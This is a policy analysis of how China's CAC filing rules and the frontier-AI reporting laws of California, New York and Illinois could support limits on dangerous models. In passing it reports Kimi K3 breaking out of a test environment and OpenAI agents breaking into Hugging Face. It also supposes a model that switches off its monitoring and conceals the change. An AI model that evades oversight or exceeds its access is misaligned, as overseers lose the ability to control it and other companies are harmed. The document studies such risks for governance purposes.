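One lawyer said the CAC was already struggling with its filings in 2024, the year it eased its data-export assessments under similar pressure. The number of filings has kept growing since then. In April 2026, the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including unfiled services, and in June it opened a public complaints platform.

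An overloaded CAC may examine each case less closely, but testing for dangerous capabilities would require it to examine some cases much more closely. The leading companies alone could keep a team of testers busy. Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, an average of about 12 a month, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

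Very few of those models would need a full examination, though. In October 2026 the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, published draft export controls that set one threshold at two trillion parameters. Only four Chinese models had passed that size since mid-2024, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A team examining four models in two years could spend months on each.

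Regulators already sort services this way. Yin and colleagues note that AI companion services must undergo a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered users, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. User numbers are a poor guide to hacking ability, but the example shows that the CAC can concentrate on a few services and leave some checking to others. In August 2024, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised companies a simpler filing process, along with better standards for testing models' safety and responding to emergencies.

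The workload objection is therefore the easiest of the five to answer, provided the CAC sends only high-risk models through the full process. The CAC would still have to find people who can run the tests.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

In mid-2026 two Chinese companies gave away models that came close to the best American ones on several benchmarks. By early July, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had become the first Chinese language model to rank among the world's top three on leading benchmarks, according to *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026). On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which it called the first open-weight model to approach three trillion parameters, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026).

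Moonshot uploaded K3's weights on 27 July. Ten days earlier, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of weights for such a capable model, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* thought that both models seemed to have been released without close scrutiny, and that the Chinese government did not appear to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. This is one observer's impression, published before the K3 weights were released. The same contributor thought that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval for a model they knew to be dangerous, and outsiders would not see those conversations.

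SemiAnalysis found published, model-specific safety results for only 31 of the 857 Chinese releases it reviewed, including nine whose results were published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, so the published results don't show how much testing they did.

Two foreign government bodies, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability in the days between its launch and the planned release of its weights, and published the results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Ding and Anderson add that K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments,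 though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

Nobody can recall published weights, so a limit based on the filing would have to take effect before the upload. It is unclear whether the filing requirement applies when a company uploads weights to a foreign website and offers no service in China.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives the best reply. He argues that Beijing could certainly stop its companies from releasing weights, by "legal or other means", and infers that officials did not see GLM-5.2 or K3 as an unacceptable risk. He adds that they might have been content with the releases because open models win users abroad, help start-ups attract investment and talent, and undercut expensive American rivals. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China itself could change that calculation, but evidently had not yet.

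Such a judgement looks reasonable given the British and American results, because both models were well behind the leading American models at hacking. But Webster's inference holds only if officials knew roughly what the models could do. If they had not checked, their inaction is weak evidence of how they would treat a more dangerous model.

Three ChinaTalk contributors put the chance that China's first model on a par with Mythos would be released with minimal intervention at 20%, 35% and 45%. There have been some signs of caution since then. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and MOFCOM's draft would require export licences for the weights of leading models. If Beijing restricts open weights, it may therefore use trade controls and leave the CAC's filing system unchanged.

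### Who could stop a training run

China has no single AI regulator. The CAC and six other central bodies issued the Interim Measures together, as Library of Congress' *China* (2023) records, and Article 16 tells departments to supervise generative AI according to their existing duties. Legal 500 describes how they divide the work:

- The CAC runs the filing and the security assessments, and coordinates the other agencies.
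- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps write technical standards and ethics rules.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees policy on AI research and innovation.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning commission, supports AI infrastructure.

None of these roles, as Legal 500 describes them, includes the power to order a company to stop training a model. The CAC comes closest, but the strongest measure in Article 21 itself is suspending a service. Officials have to rely on other laws for harsher penalties. According to PwC's Chinese-language edition, the final version removed the fines and the power to end a service that were in the April 2023 draft.

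The planning commission has strong powers in related areas. It led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, according to ChinaTalk's article on the MOFCOM draft. But that review concerned a foreign takeover, and a Chinese company training a model with its own money would not trigger such a review. The commission's role in infrastructure might give it some influence over where large training runs can take place.

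In practice China's leaders might just tell a company to stop, and few Chinese companies would refuse, whereas a US company could go to court. But someone in government would first have to know about the run and recognise the danger, and the filing system provides neither piece of information in advance. The officials best placed to notice may also be reluctant to warn others, because the industry ministry and the planning commission are both responsible for helping AI grow. Another ChinaTalk contributor worried that outside advisers have a similar conflict, since everyone with enough expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race.

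### New standards or new law

Regulators could fix some of these weaknesses without new legislation. They could quickly write new standards under Article 17 that add the capability tests Hogue-Spears proposes. The national standards committee, TC260, published its final *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) within five months of the October 2023 draft that set pass marks for chatbots.

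A standard could not remove the exemption for research and internal use, because the exemption is in Article 2 of the Interim Measures. The seven bodies that issued the Measures could in principle amend that article, but they would still lack an explicit power to refuse permission for a training run. Under Article 23, providers must obtain a permit where "laws and administrative regulations" require one, which suggests that the drafters did not think they could create a permit in the Measures themselves. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, so it could create a training permit without waiting for the legislature.

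A full AI law would be a more durable basis for limits on frontier AI, and the National People's Congress put one on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026. Legal 500 found no official draft. It describes a model law, written by a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, that would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities, but this is an academic proposal with no legal force.

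## The case that US state reporting laws could be extended

China's filing rules exempt models used only by their developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest US developers to report on their models, including those used only internally. The laws also specify who must report, to which office and by when, whereas in China officials settled much of this in practice. None of the three laws gives officials the power to refuse a model. The case for extending them is that a legislature could add that power much faster than it could create the rest of what a limit needs.

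### What SB 53 requires in California

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold if its developer adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

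A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model and intends to use that much computation. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

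Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages these risks. The framework has to cover ten topics, and several of them bear directly on a limit:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
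- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
- how it handles risks from internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight

The company must follow its own framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Smaller developers' reports contain little more than the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the full version for five years.

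Much of what happens before release goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
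- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

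SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no law. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that these employees can sue over retaliation. This part of the act applies to a frontier developer's general-purpose models of any size, so an employee could report a dangerous model that was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

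Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the reporting rules. The penalties apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking a promise in its own framework.

### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She thought the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

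The amended act follows SB 53 closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, although New York's text adds that a company must describe its approach "in detail". The two laws differ mostly in how they are administered.

According to the bill text from the New York State Senate, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. A company needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California it can choose its own schedule.

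New York also requires registration. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. The requirement is a little like a permit, but the act gives the office no power to reject a complete statement.

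The large developers pay for the office in proportionate shares, so the state already has a way to fund the officials who would enforce a limit.

Illinois used nearly the same definitions in SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports also go to the state Attorney General. Registration starts in January 2027, and companies renew it every year.

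Illinois mainly adds an annual independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls. Auditors must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and can see unredacted documents. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

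MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that supporters of audits had failed to get them into the California and New York laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as part of a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work.

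| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 |
| Main recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
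| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for reporting failures | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is right about New York but wrongly presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's approach.

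### California prepares for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who would do such checking. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to start designating "independent verification organizations", according to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028 the agency must publish what an applicant has to show, including technical expertise and independence from the companies it assesses, and must have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that fails to meet the requirements. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

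No developer has to use one of these organisations. An audit may still help a company in court when someone claims that an AI system caused harm, because a judge or jury can consider the audit, though it does not bind them.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version from March 2026, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also had the Government Operations Agency handle reports of auditor misconduct.

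The standards on independence may prove important. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated, using about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. SB 813 doesn't forbid such an arrangement, but it requires the state to consider whether a verifier's financial relationships could affect its judgement.

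State Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead on assessing AI's risks because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to. If California later adopted a capability limit, SB 813 would give it a pool of testers whose qualifications the state had already checked.

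### One model in three states

Suppose a San Francisco company with revenue of $2 billion in 2027 starts training a new model in March 2028. It plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 88 days at 40% utilisation. The company already sells an older frontier model across the United States.

It has therefore registered in New York and Illinois and published its framework. The registrations name the company but not the models it is training, and California has no register of developers. On the first day of training, all three states know who the company is and what it has promised to do about dangerous models, but they may not know that the run has started.

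By June the model is ready, and the company's engineers begin using it to write software. The framework has to describe how the company reviews the risks before relying on a model this way. When the company assesses the risks from that use, it sends each state a summary at the next quarterly deadline. That summary may be the states' first official notice of the model, roughly six months after training began if the timing is unlucky.

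In July an engineer finds that, outside any test, the model switched off part of the system that monitors it and concealed the change. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company has to report it. It must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that this was a critical safety incident, and California within 15 days of discovering it. If managers decide not to report it, the employees who assess such risks have legal protection if they go to the Attorney General in California or Illinois.

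Before the launch in September, the company's tests show that the model's hacking ability exceeds a threshold in the company's framework. Under the framework, only vetted customers may use a model above that threshold. The company is now legally required to follow that rule. It can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

It then releases the model to vetted customers, along with a transparency report that summarises the tests. Illinois also requires those summaries in a machine-readable format. The company does not need any state's approval to launch. The Illinois auditor later checks whether the company followed its framework, and sees the test records that the public version leaves out. If the company substantially modified the model, it would need to produce another transparency report.

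If the company had concealed the July incident, the three states could together fine it up to $3 million for a first violation and up to $7 million for a repeat violation.

### Why California wanted the reports

In the findings that open SB 53, lawmakers explain why they thought the act necessary. They wrote that incident reporting "enables the government to monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. They also wrote that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

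The legislature thus expected the reports to lead to action and expected to return to the subject. The findings do not themselves give officials any powers. But SB 53 also directs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, so a state office could cite the findings to defend a demanding reading of the reporting duties. New York copied much of this language in shortened form. In its version, reporting helps the government "monitor effectively", but there is no mention of a response.

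The findings cite the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Newsom had asked for their advice when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The group recommended more disclosure by developers, outside assessment of risks, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. All four now appear in at least one state's law.

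They also argued in their report that early choices about how to govern a technology can shape what happens for decades. That gives reason to expect later rules to reuse SB 53's definitions and reporting channels, and equal reason to worry that a state that starts with disclosure will never move beyond it.

Cuéllar had made a related proposal in July 2023 with Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. They called for a national registry of large AI models. Developers would have to register their models and give the government information about them, so that officials could understand what companies were building while deciding what other rules to write.

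New York and Illinois now have part of such a registry. Their lists of developers are public, and officials will know whom to call in an emergency. However, each entry describes a company, whereas Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly wanted a registry of models. An official who wanted to restrict every model above some size would still have to identify those models.

### From a company's promise to a public rule

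A capability limit has to define what a model must not be able to do. Legislators would struggle to write that definition from scratch, because they would have to specify how much help with a weapon is too much and how to measure it. The state laws require each large developer to publish its own definition and test its models against it.

SB 53 also makes those answers legally binding to some extent. The company decides what to promise, but if it writes that it won't release a model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard, and then releases one without that safeguard, it has failed to comply with its framework and the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

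A later act could remove that choice in stages. A legislature might first forbid companies from weakening a threshold while a model that exceeds it is in use. It could then set a minimum standard, based on the strictest thresholds that several developers already apply. Finally, it could require a company to get a state office's consent before releasing a model above the standard or using one extensively in-house. This last stage would be a true capability limit. By then, officials would have several years of frameworks, test summaries and audit reports to learn from.

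A developer may expect the state to turn its published threshold into law, which would give it a reason to write a vague threshold or set one so high that no model will reach it soon. The list of ten required topics doesn't specify how precise a developer's answers must be. Illinois's auditors could discourage vagueness, because they must report whether the company has substantially complied, and it's hard to confirm compliance with a threshold nobody can measure. A minimum standard would address the problem more directly.

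The definition of catastrophic risk is another possible starting point, because all three states use it and it lists specific dangers. Turning it into a limit would take a lot of technical work, since testers can measure whether a model finds flaws in software but not whether it will contribute to a billion dollars in damage.

A compute limit could use the laws more directly, because they already set a compute threshold. SB 53 covers a developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the legislature would not need a new way to cover unfinished models. The act might also help the state find large computing clusters. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and calls for an analysis of California's public, private and non-profit cloud computing infrastructure. That work goes ahead only if the legislature funds it, and the analysis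 may not be detailed enough to show who could carry out a large training run.

Sharing information with the federal government would also matter, because a limit on frontier models would work better nationally than in one state. All three laws let state officials pass incident reports to the federal government or other public bodies. New York's also mentions the summaries about internal use, which would be more useful than incident reports for spotting a dangerous model before an incident. If the federal government introduces equivalent incident reporting, New York can accept it in place of its own, but the state's office still receives copies.

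### What officials could tighten by rule

New York's office has the most freedom. When it makes rules to implement the act, it may consider new reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, but the list isn't exhaustive. The office could probably ask for full test results instead of summaries, or require a company to notify it before starting a training run above 10^26 operations.

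The registration rules might achieve the same result. New York's disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the Illinois act has a similar provision for its agency. If either state asked companies to list their planned training runs, every new run would presumably be a material change that required an updated statement. A company could not lawfully go ahead in that state without updating its statement. Officials would then have advance notice of large runs, which China's filing system does not provide.

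A company could challenge this in court. Both acts go on to list what the statement must identify, which is only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A judge might decide that the general phrase covers only other details of the same kind, not a firm's research plans. New York is in the stronger position because it has a separate power over reporting, while the provisions of the Illinois act that set out developers' duties contain no general power to make rules.

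California gave its officials much less discretion. The Office of Emergency Services can design the reporting process and accept equivalent federal rules. From January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the act covers, but only the legislature can make the changes. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented these recommendations as the way to keep the law up to date. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify this, which are also the right questions to ask about a compute limit.

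The legislature made that choice deliberately. Digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that earlier versions of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model and required large developers to have annual audits from 2030. The legislature dropped both provisions. However, SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency revise its criteria for verifiers without new legislation, so the agency could ask them to show that they can test for hacking or biological capabilities.

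Each of the three states would need a new act to impose any actual restriction. Some of the existing provisions let officials ask for more information, but nothing in them suggests that a reporting rule could forbid a company to train or release a model. An agency also could not raise the maximum penalties, change the 10^26 threshold, or require a California developer to hire a verifier.

State legislatures have been willing to pass new AI acts. Within a year of SB 53, New York had added registration and a rule-making office, Illinois had added audits, and California had begun to set standards for auditors. Each state borrowed definitions or procedures from the others, much as the CAC did from its own earlier rules. But these additions have all made it easier to check what developers say. The one provision that would have restricted releases was in the RAISE bill that New York's legislature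 considered in 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, but the amended act has no such ban.

A new act takes time to pass, even with enough support. SB 53 took just under nine months from introduction to signature, though it mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing.

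## The case that US state laws could not carry a limit

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have restricted frontier models directly. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to ban unreasonably risky releases, but Governor Hochul's amendments removed the ban. Critics conclude that both states settled on disclosure because they did not want limits. They also doubt that courts would uphold a state limit or that state offices could run one. The first big test of the reporting laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

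### What legislators removed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. According to the digest on LegiPlex, a legislative database, SB 1047 would have required developers to meet several conditions before training a covered model, including having a way to shut it down fully and promptly and a written safety and security protocol. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, says SB 1047 also included annual outside audits and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

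The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 1047 originally included the same prohibition. New York's bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation, so the ban could have covered some in-house use too.

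| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE bill (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10%, then 30% of computing cost | $1 million each | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

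Newsom seems to have vetoed SB 1047 because of its restrictions, as critics argue, rather than for the reason he gave. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". But he later accepted SB 53, which lacks those restrictions but also defines a frontier model by training compute and puts its heaviest duties on the biggest companies.

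The deleted provisions also would not have required a permit. Each developer would have judged the risk of its own model, and the state could have sued a developer that judged badly. Neither legislature has voted to make developers wait for an official's approval.

Defenders of the state laws reply that the definitions and reporting duties survived and the politics have changed. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to work with outside experts on stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent verifiers working inside the companies among the ideas he wanted them to consider. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that parts of this came from the bill he had vetoed.

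The recommendations followed two months later and went further than SB 1047 in some respects. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing both during training and before release. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

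Such a cap would be a capability limit that applies inside the company. For now it is only a recommendation, which the legislature would have to pass, and Newsom's last term ends in January 2027. Still, the votes and vetoes of 2024 and 2025 are a much weaker guide to what California would accept than they were a year ago.

### Whether Washington could block a state limit

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law for frontier AI. The main attempts to override state rules over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

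President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the US Attorney General to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His group makes the same objection to the Federal Trade Commission, which in July proposed a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

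The administration may not need to win in court to weaken state laws, though. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the Colorado act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Polis signed a milder replacement based mainly on notices to the public. Butler's group complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

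The White House opposed a Utah bill, HB 286, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but contained no limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration told the leader of the state senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. The administration would presumably fight a ban on training or release even harder. Its opposition does not seem to have hurt the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

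Congress has moved away from a broad ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A House draft from June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on these developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would block most of the improvements sought by people who want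 to build on the reporting laws. Bans on training or release are not among the three areas, but a company fighting such a ban would surely argue that it was a new obligation about risk.

On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the section into "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected the public more than federal law did. She had not released a full text by the end of the month, and it is unclear who would decide which law was more protective. A state limit on frontier models would have a good chance of passing that test.

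The November 2026 elections also favour the states. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The new Congress looks unlikely to pass a broad freeze on state laws, though President Trump could veto a bill that protects stricter state rules.

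Some defenders of state AI laws would still leave the most serious risks to the federal government. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, at a debate in December, opposed broad pre-emption but said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for stronger state reporting laws but argues that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to act on national security. On this view, states could collect much of the information needed for a limit, but the federal government would impose the limit.

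### Interstate commerce and free speech

Even without a federal statute, the Constitution restricts what a state can do to businesses in other states. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce, or that burden it far more than they benefit the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although most of the farms were outside California. The state could defend a ban on selling access to a dangerous model on similar grounds.

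A compute limit would be harder for a single state to defend than a release limit. A San Francisco company can train its model in a Texas data centre and use it only in-house, so it might sell nothing in California that the state could regulate. California could argue that the engineers who direct the training work there, but if it won, the company could move the engineers to another state. A release limit is easier to impose because a company that wants Californian customers has to offer its model to them.

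The First Amendment affects disclosure more directly. It restricts laws that force people or companies to speak, and xAI has used it to challenge another Californian law, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish summaries of the training data for their generative AI systems. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*, xAI argues that AB 2013 compels speech and regulates its content, so the state must meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The company also claims that disclosure would expose its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Sokhansanj, a lawyer who has analysed the case, thinks these arguments could be raised again against future state and federal transparency laws.

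xAI's arguments against AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law, have not succeeded so far. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" and had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their training-data summaries.

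The ruling was preliminary and concerned a modest law. SB 53 requires more sensitive information, but it lets companies redact what they publish and keeps their reports to the state out of public records. A court that objected to forced publication might still uphold a requirement to report confidentially to a regulator.

A limit would also raise First Amendment questions. Training a model does not look much like speech, but publishing its weights looks more like it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A court could decide differently about weights because they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read as a program, but a state ban on open weights would certainly be challenged on First Amendment grounds.

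### Standards, fines and staff

Critics say that even if a state limit survived in court, the state would have no standard to enforce, because each company writes its own. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* similarly objects that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets regulators require particular safeguards. Gluck found that neither SB 53 nor the 2025 RAISE bill required any specific test.

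Developers give California summaries of their assessments of internal use, but the state sets no minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena point out that a rule of this kind gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously, or not at all.

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of the company's own safety commitments. OpenAI disputed this, and the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept its promises. SB 53 gives the state no say over whether a model is too dangerous to release.

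The fines are also small. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU's 3% maximum would be at least $15 million for the same company. A developer that expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a model would not give it up to avoid SB 53's penalty. Fines for multiple violations can add up, and an investigation costs a company more than the fine, but a limit would need a much higher penalty or a court order to stop. A legislature could write either into the act that created the limit, so this problem is fairly easy to fix.

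Finding the staff would take longer. SB 53 reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. California does not appear to have published a budget or headcount for its work on them. New York will fund its new office by charging developers, but it will still have to recruit staff. Agencies in both states would compete with the companies they oversee for specialists.

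Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has been building his office's own expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, but it gives no staff numbers. The complaint his office later filed against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta. That is a substantial team for one lawsuit, but a capability limit would also need people who can test models.

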